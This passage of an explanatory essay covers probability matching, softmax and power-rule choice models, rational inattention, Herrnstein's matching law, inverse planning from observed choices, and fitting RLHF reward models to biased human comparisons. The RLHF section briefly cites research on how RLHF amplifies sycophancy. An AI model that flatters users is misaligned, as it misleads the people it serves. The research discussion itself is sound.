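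Interruptions do not always produce the right probabilities, though. Suppose an agent runs the repeated inference described earlier on two actions with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and is equally likely to be interrupted after one round or nine. It chooses the better action 79% of the time, compared with 88% if it always stopped after five rounds.

Ortega and Lee also show that the same formula can describe caution. They imagine an opponent who can reduce the agent's payoffs after seeing its choice probabilities, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction. If the agent relied on one action, that action would be an attractive target, so its best strategy is to spread its choices according to softmax. The opponent's best reply leaves every action with the same net payoff. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether the agent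 lacked computing power or expected interference.

### Paying for information

The agents considered so far know how good each action is, or can find out by simulation. In economic models of rational inattention, an agent does not know the payoffs and decides how much to learn about them. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, assume that it pays λ for each unit by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty. They justify this cost by imagining an agent that asks yes-or-no questions and pays for each one, since the reduction in uncertainty is proportional to the expected number of questions. They prove that if the payoffs are v1, v2 and so on, the agent chooses action i with probability

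P(i) = P0(i) × exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P0(j) × exp(v_j/λ).

This is softmax with β = 1/λ. However, the optimisation determines P0(i), the probability that the agent chooses action i before learning anything about the current payoffs. P0(i) therefore changes when information becomes easier or harder to acquire, whereas the action prior in the power rule stays fixed.

In the earlier task, a light comes on at the left in 70% of trials. If a correct guess is worth 1 and the person can pay for clues about where the light will appear, their choices depend on λ. When λ is above about 1.18, with uncertainty measured in natural logarithms, the clues cost too much, so the person always guesses left and is right 70% of the time. At λ = 1, they guess left in 93% of trials and are right in 73%. At λ = 0.5, they guess left in 76% and are right in 88%. As λ approaches zero and clues become free, the share of left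 guesses approaches 70%, as in probability matching, but the share of correct guesses approaches 100%.

Rational inattention therefore does not explain why someone would match when there is nothing to learn. Sally already knows that her buttons work 10% and 90% of the time. If the outcome is determined randomly after she presses, paying attention cannot help her, and the model predicts that she always presses b. Rational inattention could explain some mistakes if she had to work out which button was which.

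The model does solve the problem of the red and blue buses, without the manual adjustment to the prior that the power rule needed. Matějka and McKay show that a commuter who knows the two buses always have the same payoff drives just as often after the second bus is added. Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because it can change what is worth learning. This never happens under the power rule if the prior weights are fixed.

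*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) connects the two kinds of prior. Its formula replaces P0(i) with

φ(i)^η × P0(i)^(1 − η),

where φ(i) is a fixed weight that reflects how much exposure the option gets. At η = 0, the weights are those in Matějka and McKay's formula. At η = 1, they are fixed, like the action prior. The inverse temperature remains 1/λ in either case.

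Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on the form of the information cost. Even with that form, λ may reflect the situation as much as the person. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), for example, lets the cost of information vary with the characteristics of the market. If the cost is zero, people learn which option is better and always choose it.

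### Paying for reasoning

An agent might have all the information it needs and still have to work out what to do. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes models in which agents weigh the benefits of further reasoning against its cost from models in which information is costly. Ilut and Valchev's model in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (2024) is of the first type. The agent is unsure how valuable its actions are. It learns from past results at no cost, and can also reason about the problem at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the reasoning removes.

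The agent then chooses by softmax, with a temperature that depends on its remaining uncertainty. Its choices are more random when the problem is unfamiliar and become sharper as it learns. If reasoning takes no resources, the agent removes all its uncertainty and maximises utility.

But the softmax formula in Ilut and Valchev's model comes from a requirement that the agent randomise, not from the effort of reasoning. The agent must randomise by at least an amount proportional to its remaining uncertainty, because trying different actions helps it learn. Without this requirement, it would always take the action that looked best, even though reasoning would still take effort and errors could make the wrong action look best. A low β in their model can therefore mean that the agent has more reason to explore.

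*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also uses an inverse temperature that changes during the task. While a participant gathers evidence, the inverse temperature depends on how many usable observations are available, so choices start out exploratory and become more consistent with the participant's beliefs. A separate parameter sets how sharply those beliefs determine the final choice. Estimates of β from early and late choices could therefore differ even if the participant's reasoning ability had not changed.

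## What people and animals do

Most of the evidence on whether people match or maximise comes from prediction tasks like the earlier one, in which a light comes on at the left in 70% of trials. If we assume an even prior, we can calculate k from the share of left guesses by dividing its log-odds by ln(0.7/0.3).

| Share of left guesses | Equivalent k | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 54% |
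| 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 85% | 2.0 | 64% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 68% |
| 100% | no finite value | 70% |

### Matching when the odds are known

Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, describe an experiment with ten pairs of upside-down cups, each with one green cup and one red. The experimenters hid a dollar coin under one cup in each pair, rolling a die with seven green faces and three red ones to decide which. Participants knew this, guessed once for each pair, and kept the coins they found. The two most common responses were to guess green ten times, which wins $7 on average, and to guess green seven times and red three times, which wins $5.80.

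If half of a group maximised and the other half matched, 85% of their guesses would be green. This corresponds to a k of about 2, although no member would have that k. A value of k fitted to a group's average can therefore be wrong for every member.

When the experimenters described both strategies after the game, over 40% of those who had matched said that always guessing green would earn more. Other participants, who compared the strategies before playing, maximised more often than a control group. Koehler and James conclude that people often don't think of maximising. They suggest that people automatically expect seven greens and three reds, then make their guesses fit that expectation.

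One experiment tested this idea by changing how the task looked. Some participants played one game of chance ten times, while others played ten different games, such as rolling a die and spinning a wheel, with the same 70% and 30% odds in each. Only 3% of those who played different games matched the odds exactly, compared with 38% of those who repeated one game. 70% of those who played different games always chose the likelier outcome, compared with 44% of those who repeated one game. The success probabilities were identical, so differences in k between the groups must come from how people thought about the task.

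Rubinstein (2002) told students the mix of colours in a deck, then asked them to guess the colours of five cards drawn from it at random and sealed in envelopes. Green was the most common colour, but only 42% of one class and 38% of another guessed green for all five. About 30% matched, typically by guessing two greens and one of each other colour. With 36 green cards in a deck of 100, five green guesses would be right 1.8 times on average, and the mixed guesses about 1.4 times.

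### Pay, feedback and practice

People can learn to maximise. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave participants large financial incentives, regular feedback and extensive training in three experiments. After every 50 trials, participants saw their success rate and the rate an optimal strategy would have achieved. Many participants adopted the best strategy in each experiment, and the incentives, feedback and training all contributed. According to Koehler and James, 6 of 16 participants chose the better option at least 50 times in a row in a 300-trial experiment, and 8 of 12 did so in an 1,800-trial experiment.

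Shanks and colleagues regard these results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James are more struck by how long people took to adopt a better strategy, despite repeated hints that one existed. Both readings fit the data, since people can do better than matching, but some keep matching for hundreds of trials.

Feedback can move people towards maximising even when it provides no new information. Koehler and James describe an experiment by Newell and Rakow in which participants knew the exact probabilities from the start. Those who saw the outcomes of their guesses still moved further towards maximising than those who did not. One possible reason is that guessing the more likely outcome brings more rewards and gradually becomes a habit.

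In one experiment that Koehler and James review, people matched less when they had to do a second task at the same time, and another experiment found no difference. These results do not support the idea that k measures how much thinking a person can do, because distraction should then lower k. However, people who scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to maximise in the cups game (correlation 0.40). Koehler and James suggest that matching comes to mind easily but takes effort to carry out, because a matcher has to keep track of earlier guesses while a maximiser can repeat the same guess.

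### Preschoolers' guesses

Four- and five-year-olds also guess roughly in proportion to the odds. Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, let children count coloured blocks into a container, then poured the blocks into an opaque bag. An experimenter knocked the bag over beside a toy, which lit up as if a block had fallen into it. The child then guessed the block's colour. Children received no feedback and no reward for a correct guess.

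The table shows how often children guessed the most common colour on their first trial. The values of k again assume an even prior.

| Proportions of colours | Children | Guessed the most common colour | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 25 | 84% | 0.6 |
| 80:20 | 40 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 75:25 | 25 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 82:9:9 | 50 | 72% | 0.7 |
| 64:18:18 | 50 | 48% | 0.5 |

Denison and colleagues also fitted a line relating the log-odds of children's guesses to the log-odds of the blocks in the two-colour conditions. Its estimated slope, which has the same meaning as k, was 0.595 (95% confidence interval 0.205 to 0.985). The children therefore responded somewhat less strongly to the proportions than exact matchers would.

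The same pattern would appear if most children matched and some guessed at random. Denison and colleagues compared this explanation with one in which some children guessed at random and the rest always chose the most common colour. The two-colour results were about four times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, and the three-colour results about seven times as probable, which is fairly modest evidence for the first. They acknowledge that a maximiser whose memory was less reliable when the colours were closer in number might fit better than the version they tested.

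Another experiment tested whether children were just guessing the colour they had seen most often. One bag held 14 red blocks and 6 blue ones, and a second held 2 blue blocks. The experimenter shuffled the bags and knocked one over. The probability of a blue block was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%, although most of the blocks were red. Children guessed blue in 68% of trials. When the experimenter poured all the blocks into one bag instead, red had a probability of 64% and children guessed it in 67% of trials. The children evidently took into account how the block was chosen, even though hardly any of them could explain their guesses by referring to the numbers of blocks.

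### When the aim is to avoid something

Most experiments ask people to find a reward, but DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations*, also asked them to hide. Participants played hide-and-seek on a computer, with varying numbers of rooms. The best strategy for seekers was to always search the room where the opponent hid most often, and for hiders it was to always choose the room the opponent searched least.

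DiBerardino and Anderson describe seekers' choices as a mixture of matching and maximising. For hiders, they propose a mixture of always choosing the safest room and "antimatching", a reversed form of matching. They report that hiders mostly chose the safest room. They suggest that people are more careful when avoiding something because a hunted animal could die if it fails, whereas a hunter may only lose a meal.

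With two rooms, antimatching is ordinary probability matching applied to the chance of staying hidden. If the opponent searches the first room 70% of the time, hiding in the second succeeds 70% of the time, and an antimatcher hides there 70% of the time. With more rooms, the two rules differ. DiBerardino and Anderson define antimatching as a reflection around equal probabilities, so with n rooms, an antimatcher hides in a given room with probability 2/n − p, where p is the probability that the opponent searches that room.

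Suppose the opponent searches three rooms with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reflection gives probabilities of about 7%, 37% and 57%. The chances of staying hidden are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so probability matching would give 20%, 35% and 45%. No single value of k turns one set of probabilities into the other. The reflection can also give a negative probability when the opponent strongly favours one room, and DiBerardino and Anderson then use the nearest valid set of probabilities.

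People who mix maximising with matching also depart from the power rule in ordinary prediction tasks. Someone who does each half the time would choose a 70% option on 85% of trials and a 90% option on 95%. These rates correspond to k values of 2.0 and 1.3, so an estimate of k from one task would not predict this person's choices in the other.

### The matching law

Richard Herrnstein's matching law has a similar name to probability matching but describes a different pattern. If B1 and B2 are the numbers of times an animal chooses two options, and R1 and R2 are the numbers of rewards it gets from them, the law is

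B1/B2 = R1/R2.

Rearranging this gives R1/B1 = R2/B2, so both options bring the same average reward per choice. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein proposes that behaviour becomes stable when every option the animal still uses brings the same average reward.

Sally, who presses her vending machine's better button 90% of the time, is a probability matcher but violates the matching law. In 100 presses, she gets about 81 cookies from button b and one from button a. She chooses b nine times as often as a but gets 81 times as many cookies from it. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) points out that when the success probabilities are fixed, maximisers satisfy the matching law and probability matchers do not. If Sally pressed only b, she would satisfy the law because she would be using no other option to compare it with.

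The matching law is more informative when an option improves while the animal leaves it alone. Suppose that before each press, an empty left lever has a 20% chance of loading a food pellet and an empty right lever has a 10% chance. Each pellet stays until the animal presses that lever. An animal that always pressed left would get food on 20% of its presses. An animal that chose each press at random, with a 69% chance of pressing left, would satisfy the matching law and get food on 26.5% of its presses. No other fixed probability does better, so the matching law and maximising agree here, at least among animals that choose each press independently. But strictly alternating between the levers would give food on 27.5% of presses.

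Real animals often deviate from the exact law. In 1974 the psychologist William Baum proposed a generalised version,

B1/B2 = b × (R1/R2)^s,

where b is a bias towards one option and s is the animal's sensitivity to reward. Estimates of s for pigeons are typically around 0.8, so a pigeon that got nine times as many rewards from one key would peck it about six times as often. Researchers call this undermatching.

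The formula has the same form as the power rule's odds, with b in place of the prior odds and s in place of k. But s and k measure responses to different things. The rewards an animal receives depend on how often it chooses each option, whereas a success probability does not. If each option has a fixed success probability, R1 is q1 × B1 and R2 is q2 × B2. Substituting these into the generalised law with no bias, and solving for the choice ratio, gives

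B1/B2 = (q1/q2)^(s/(1 − s)).

The equivalent k is therefore s/(1 − s). Probability matching corresponds to s = 0.5, and a sensitivity of 0.8 corresponds to k = 4. As s approaches 1, k grows without limit and the animal maximises. So an animal that undermatches by Herrnstein's standard can be much closer to maximising than a probability matcher is. This conversion assumes that an animal's sensitivity would stay the same with fixed odds, which may not be true because the evidence for the matching law comes mainly from schedules in which rewards become available after random intervals.

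### How far ahead an action's effects are credited

*Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum of policy search* (Seung, 2004) explains the matching law as the result of learning with a short memory. The learner adjusts its choices after each reward, and the result depends crucially on which earlier choices get credit for that reward.

Consider a learner that chooses option 1 with probability p. Let x be 1 when it chooses option 1 and 0 when it chooses option 2. After receiving reward r, it changes its log-odds of choosing option 1 by

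η × r × (sum of x − p over the choices that get credit),

where η is a small learning rate. If the learner has recently chosen option 1 more often than p would predict, a reward makes it choose option 1 more often in future.

When only the latest choice gets credit, the average change is η × p × (1 − p) × (r1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the average rewards per choice of the two options. The learner so stops changing when r1 equals r2, which is Herrnstein's law. When credit extends far enough into the past, its updates also reflect how its choices affect later rewards, and it approaches maximising.

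A task from Sakai and Fukai shows the difference. Option 1 is always rewarded if the previous choice was option 2, and never if it was option 1. Option 2 is rewarded 40% of the time if the previous choice was also option 2, and 20% of the time otherwise. A learner that credits each reward only to its latest choice settles into choosing option 1 on 75% of trials and is rewarded on 25%. If it also credits the choice before, it settles into choosing option 1 on only 25% of trials and is rewarded on 45%. It could be rewarded on 60% of trials by remembering its last choice and alternating. Sakai and Fukai prove that a learner that ignores the influence of its past choices can still maximise reward if it bases each choice on the right information about its situation.

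A long horizon also makes learning noisier and slower, because it gives credit to many choices that had nothing to do with the reward. Seung argues that a short horizon can be better when an animal has to learn quickly or when its environment keeps changing.

The horizon is different from k. In a prediction task with fixed odds, r1 and r2 are the success probabilities, so even the shortest horizon leads to maximising. Seung's account explains why animals obey the matching law in some situations, but not why people match probabilities when the left light comes on 70% of the time.

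People also neglect later effects of their choices. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues study a game with a tempting option and a patient one. The tempting option always has the higher immediate chance of a reward, but choosing it lowers the chance of a reward from both options for the next ten choices. After ten choices of the patient option, that option gives a reward 66% of the time and the tempting one 100% of the time. Choosing the patient option every time yields the most reward in the long run, but most participants did not learn to do this. Sims and colleagues then modelled an ideal learner that started without knowing how the game worked. Given what participants had seen, this learner could also conclude that the tempting option was better in the long run, so choosing it was not necessarily impulsive.

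### Other reasons for matching

People might match because they are looking for patterns. Someone who found a perfect pattern in the lights would guess left 70% of the time and always be right. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, argue that people search for such patterns even in random sequences, and that matching is a by-product of this search. In their experiment, the first half of a sequence was random and the second half contained a pattern. According to Koehler and James, participants who matched in the first half were better at exploiting the pattern in the second.

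This shows that matching and pattern search go together, but not that one causes the other. Koehler and James tested the causal claim with a bag of 30 green marbles and 10 red ones. Some participants watched a series of draws and then made 20 guesses one at a time, while others saw only the totals and stated only how many times they would guess each colour. The second group had no order to search or exploit, but they matched just as much. Koehler and James also point out that someone could keep guessing green while looking for a pattern.

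*The effects of heuristics and apophenia on probabilistic choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2018) examined whether people who tend to see patterns in random events do more probability matching. One analysis suggested that they did, but the effect reflected a link between this tendency and how participants perceived the reward probabilities.

If people expect the odds to change, they may give extra weight to recent outcomes. In the extreme case, they always guess whichever light came on last. If the left light comes on 70% of the time, they will guess left 70% of the time and be correct 58% of the time, like a probability matcher. Tsvetkov, Yan and Sanborn (2024), in *Modelling probability matching as a Bayesian sampling process*, tested a rule of this kind using a die with four sides of one colour and two of another. They found that feedback had no effect on the next response, which counts against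 the rule. They propose that people imagine a sequence of rolls and use it to make their guesses.

Expecting change does not by itself make matching optimal. If the left light is currently more likely, a person should guess left, however soon they expect the odds to change. Trying the worse option can be useful when it reveals something new, as with a lever whose payoff is unknown. But in the light task, people see which light comes on whatever they guess, so they learn nothing extra by guessing the less likely one.

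Matching is more clearly sensible when animals compete. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, imagine two animals looking for food that is at one location 75% of the time and at another 25%. An animal gets the food only if it chooses the right location and its competitor chooses the other one. If the competitor matches, choosing the first location yields food with probability 0.75 × 0.25, and choosing the second with probability 0.25 × 0.75. These are equal, so neither animal can do better by changing its choices while the other keeps matching, which makes matching by both a Nash equilibrium.

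The result depends on the sharing rule and the number of locations. If two animals at the same location split the food equally, both should always go to the first location. Under the original rule, with three locations that have food 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the equilibrium probabilities of visiting them are about 61%, 35% and 3%. In a large group that shares food, each animal does as well as it can when the group divides itself among the locations in proportion to the food. Denison and colleagues cite studies in which foraging animals split up in this way. But a group can divide 75:25 even if each animal always returns to its own location, so this pattern alone does not show that individuals match.

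Animals might have evolved to match because they often compete for food, and might keep matching even when they are alone. This would explain why they match in a laboratory, but it wouldn't make matching a good choice there. Eberhardt and Danks doubt that the explanation applies to experiments about beliefs, because one person can know the right answer without preventing others from knowing it.

### Does matching show that people are rational Bayesians?

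Eberhardt and Danks raise a more general problem for psychologists who use matching as evidence that people reason by Bayes' rule. They discuss an experiment in which children heard a story about a deer that developed itchy spots. Each day the deer encountered two possible causes, one of which was the same every day. The children then chose which one had caused the spots. The psychologists used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability an ideal reasoner would give each cause, then compared these probabilities with the proportions of children who chose them.

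This comparison assumes that children match. Suppose the evidence gives three explanations probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If every child reasoned perfectly and wanted to be right, they would all choose the third. If only 40% chose it, the result would contradict the prediction of rational choice, although psychologists would usually count it as confirmation. Eberhardt and Danks argue that four claims cannot all be true: people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, they maximise expected utility, the experiment gives everyone the same prior beliefs and utilities, and the distribution of answers matches the calculated probabilities.

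Probability matching in a group might arise from individuals who maximise but differ slightly from one another, as in McFadden's random-utility models. Eberhardt and Danks consider this promising, but know of no plausible variation that would make the group's answers match the calculated probabilities. The softmax derivation described earlier gives a variation that works mathematically. The group matches exactly if each person adds an independent extreme-value error with a scale of 1 to the logarithm of each explanation's probability, then picks the explanation with the highest total. But these errors are so large that, for any two explanations, half of the people would misjudge the odds by a factor of more than three. If the errors were half as large, the group would follow the power rule with k = 2.

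Another response is that people do not have direct access to their probabilities. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposes that the brain represents the probability of an event by how often an internal model of the world would produce it. This would address what Eberhardt and Danks call an "internal tension" in the Bayesian account, in which people perform difficult calculations but then fail at the easy task of choosing the largest result. A person who can only draw samples would need many of them to identify the most probable option reliably, though Vul and colleagues argue that a few may be enough when time is short.

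Denison and colleagues defend sampling as a practical way to explore possible explanations when there are too many to check them all. They also found that individual children varied their guesses, as sampling predicts. When children guessed three times in one session about a bag with 80% red blocks, 16 of 20 alternated between the colours. When the guesses were a week apart, half of the children guessed red every time, close to the 51% expected if each guess were an independent sample.

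This reply explains how matching could arise, but Eberhardt and Danks also ask why it is rational in the experiment itself. A child who has just counted 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones has only two possibilities to consider and no obvious time pressure. The results of Tsvetkov and colleagues raise another difficulty, because people in their die tasks were especially likely to choose the more probable colour on the first trial. If that is generally true, people who are asked only one question should maximise more often than exact matching predicts.

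Eberhardt and Danks ask psychologists to specify how people turn beliefs into choices before using those choices to test a theory of belief. Without such a rule, the same choices can fit different beliefs. If 70% of children guess red, they may think red has a probability of 70% and match (k = 1), 80% and choose with k = 0.6, or 60% and choose with k = 2.

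## Inferring goals and predicting other agents

Observers face the same problem when they infer what someone wants from what that person does. Researchers call this inference inverse planning. The observer assumes a rule for how goals lead to actions, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from an action. The conclusion depends on the observer's assumed k.

### What Sally's choice reveals

On the vending machine with the broken button, button a gives a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time, while button b gives each half the time. Suppose we think Sally is equally likely to want either snack, and we then see her press b.

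As calculated earlier, if she supposes one success, she presses b 83% of the time when she wants a cookie. When she wants a bagel, she presses it with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. If she presses b, the probability that she wants a cookie is therefore 70%. At k = 2, she presses b 96% of the time when she wants a cookie and 24% of the time when she wants a bagel, so the probability that she wants a cookie rises to 80%.

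Button b is equally good for both goals, so the evidence comes from the button she didn't press. For any k, the odds that she wants a cookie are

(0.5^k + 0.9^k) / (0.5^k + 0.1^k).

The two sums differ only in how well button a serves each goal. If Sally wanted a bagel, she passed up a much better button, and a larger k makes that less likely. If both buttons gave a cookie 90% of the time, we would learn nothing about her goal from her choice, whatever the value of k.

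The table shows what an observer concludes from one visit, and from three visits on which Sally wants the same snack.

| Assumed k | Wants a cookie, after pressing b | Wants a bagel, after pressing a | Wants a cookie, after pressing b twice and a once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.97% | 12% |

An observer who assumes k = 5 expects someone who wants a cookie to press a almost never, so a single press of a outweighs two presses of b. But if Sally wants a cookie and is a probability matcher, she presses a on one visit in six. After three visits, the observer who assumes k = 5 has a 42% chance of favouring the wrong snack, compared with 7% for one who correctly assumes k = 1.

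### Strong preferences or careful choices?

In that example, we knew how well each button served each goal. When we don't know how much someone values the options, a strong preference can look the same as a high k. Suppose a diner orders curry rather than soup 69% of the time. The diner might value the dishes at 0.9 and 0.6 and choose with k = 2, or value them at 0.81 and 0.36 and choose with k = 1. Adding dishes to the menu wouldn't help us tell which is true, because squaring every dish's utility has the same effect as raising k from 1 to 2.

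Gambles can separate the two explanations. We could offer the diner two vouchers, one with a 60% chance of their favourite dish and the other with a 30% chance. Both otherwise give their least favourite dish. If those dishes have utilities of 1 and 0, the vouchers have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.3 under either explanation. A diner with k = 1 would pick the better voucher 67% of the time, and a diner with k = 2 would pick it 80% of the time. However, this works only if the diner follows the power rule and we have set the zero of utility correctly.

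For softmax over expected utility, even choices between gambles don't help us identify the inverse temperature β, because β has meaning only relative to the utility scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a person whose β differs from the one we assume behaves like a person with rescaled rewards.

The ambiguity doesn't affect estimates of how one person trades time against money. If a traveller's fitted utility falls by 0.1 for each extra minute and 0.5 for each extra pound, a minute is worth 20p to them whatever β is. (According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), interpreting this ratio as the value of time also requires influences missing from the model to be unrelated to time and cost, a condition called exogeneity.) The ambiguity matters more when we compare people. One traveller may have larger fitted utilities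 than another because they care more about time and money, or because factors outside the model affect them less. Hess and Train (2017) note that many published papers claim to have measured differences in this overall scale, but argue that researchers cannot use choices to separate such differences from other variation in preferences.

A perfectly reliable chooser can be harder to learn from than an unreliable one. If a diner always orders curry, we learn that they prefer it, but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar result for no-regret learners, whose average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. In general, their choices reveal only their preferred action in each situation. If the learner instead follows softmax, an observer can estimate the whole reward function, because how often the learner chooses each inferior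 action shows how much worse that action is.

### Extra data and assumptions

Response times provide information that choices alone do not. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, let θ be the threshold and r the difference in reward between the options, and set the variance of the noise to 1. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these standard formulas:

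probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θr))

average decision time = θ × tanh(θr) / r,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The choice probability depends only on the product θr. A person with θ = 1 and r = 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time, and so does a more cautious person with θ = 2 and r = 0.5. But the cautious person takes four times as long, an average of 3.05 time units compared with 0.76. Choices give us θr and times give us r/θ, so together they determine both numbers.

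We still have to fix the amount of noise, because multiplying the rewards, the threshold and the standard deviation of the noise by the same number would leave both choices and decision times unchanged. We also have to subtract the time taken to read or look at the options from the recorded times.

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) applied a similar method to an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. They fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted another 40 with an error rate of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions and raised the estimates of people's patience.

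Another approach is to watch someone in more than one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can always explain a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they choose it. For Sally's original machine, this would mean that she likes pressing b for its own sake. If someone then swapped the snacks behind the buttons, this explanation would wrongly predict that she would keep pressing b. Observing her before and after the swap would therefore rule it out.

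Varying the difficulty of the choice can also reveal what kind of mistakes someone makes. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's decision from errors in carrying it out. Suppose Sally always decides on the better button but her finger slips 5% of the time. She would press the better button on 95% of visits whether the success probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4. We would estimate k as 1.3 on the first machine and 7.3 on the second, so we would know that the power rule is the wrong model. Ostwald and colleagues also recommend simulating people with known parameters to check that the planned analysis can recover those parameters.

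Researchers sometimes build in an assumption about when people pay attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person demonstrates a task to a robot, then gives further demonstrations while attending to features that the first ones left unclear. The robot's model treats the person's preferences as constant. For the extra demonstrations, it assigns a high rationality level to the features the person was told to attend to and a low level to the rest.

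Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. If Sally always presses b on the original machine, she may want a cookie and choose well, want a bagel and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and press b regardless. Watching her in more environments doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because there are no limits on what the planner can be.

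Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle what Sally wants either. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, and the explanation in which Sally wants nothing is among the shortest. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" that behaviour alone cannot supply. In the power rule, assuming that k is positive rules out the possibility that Sally reliably works against her own goals.

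### Random and systematic mistakes

With an even prior and a positive k, the power rule never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. People who hold a false belief or give in to temptation can choose the worse action most of the time, so no positive k describes their behaviour correctly.

Suppose Sally wants a cookie but has the buttons of the original machine mixed up, so she presses a on three visits. An observer who assumes that she understands the machine and matches will conclude that she wants a bagel, with odds of 729 to 1. Lowering the assumed k to 0.5 reduces the odds to 27 to 1, but the observer is still wrong. An observer who allows for false beliefs will also consider that she wants a cookie and has the buttons mixed up. More presses will never distinguish the two explanations, because she would behave the same way in either case. The observer could explain the machine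 to her and see whether she switches buttons.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The agents it models choose by softmax, but they may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter might value a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its immediate value. Such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

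Evans and colleagues consider two ways for such an agent to plan. A naive agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A softmax model without discounting can explain either journey only as noise, because the naive agent's route is inefficient whichever place it prefers and the sophisticated agent's detour would have no purpose.

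In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without inconsistent time preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same journeys, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the agent preferred the café. This is compatible with an even split, but it counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

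People gave clearer answers in another experiment, in which 120 participants had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both the doughnut visit and the detour. Other participants, who had not seen such evidence, gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than inconsistent planning, and the program ranked these explanations the same way. These experiments compare the program with human judgement about an imaginary agent, so they do not measure how accurately it would infer a real person's preferences.

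### Training AI on biased choices

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual formula gives the probability of preferring one answer as a softmax over the two rewards, with the same β for every comparison. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

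*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the choices are systematically biased. The researchers simulated feedback on questions designed to trigger biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. For each question, the feedback favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

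A fixed β cannot correct this. If the biased answer is chosen in 75% of comparisons, its fitted reward is higher by ln 3 divided by β, so changing β changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and gave a lower β to the choices more likely to be biased. With three biased choices and one correct choice, the correct answer gets the higher reward if the correct choice's β is more than three times that of the biased choices.

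| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed or random β | about 1.7% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

The method depends on the judging model recognising the bias. For the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four that it detected little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. The model also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias for calibration, and the errors were simulated, so real feedback may be harder to correct.

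The effects of a wrong β can be hard to predict. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, in small grid worlds. The effect on the learned choice probabilities depended on both the amount of data and the size of the error in β. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to incorrect rewards, and proposes learning the model from data instead.

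Sometimes no set of rewards fits every comparison. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which answer b beats answer d in 98% of comparisons, d beats c in 94%, and c beats b in 64%. These preferences form a cycle, so any set of rewards must rank at least one pair incorrectly. The average log-odds between two groups of answers favour one group, but the best-fitting rewards favour the other.

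### Are random choices mistakes at all?

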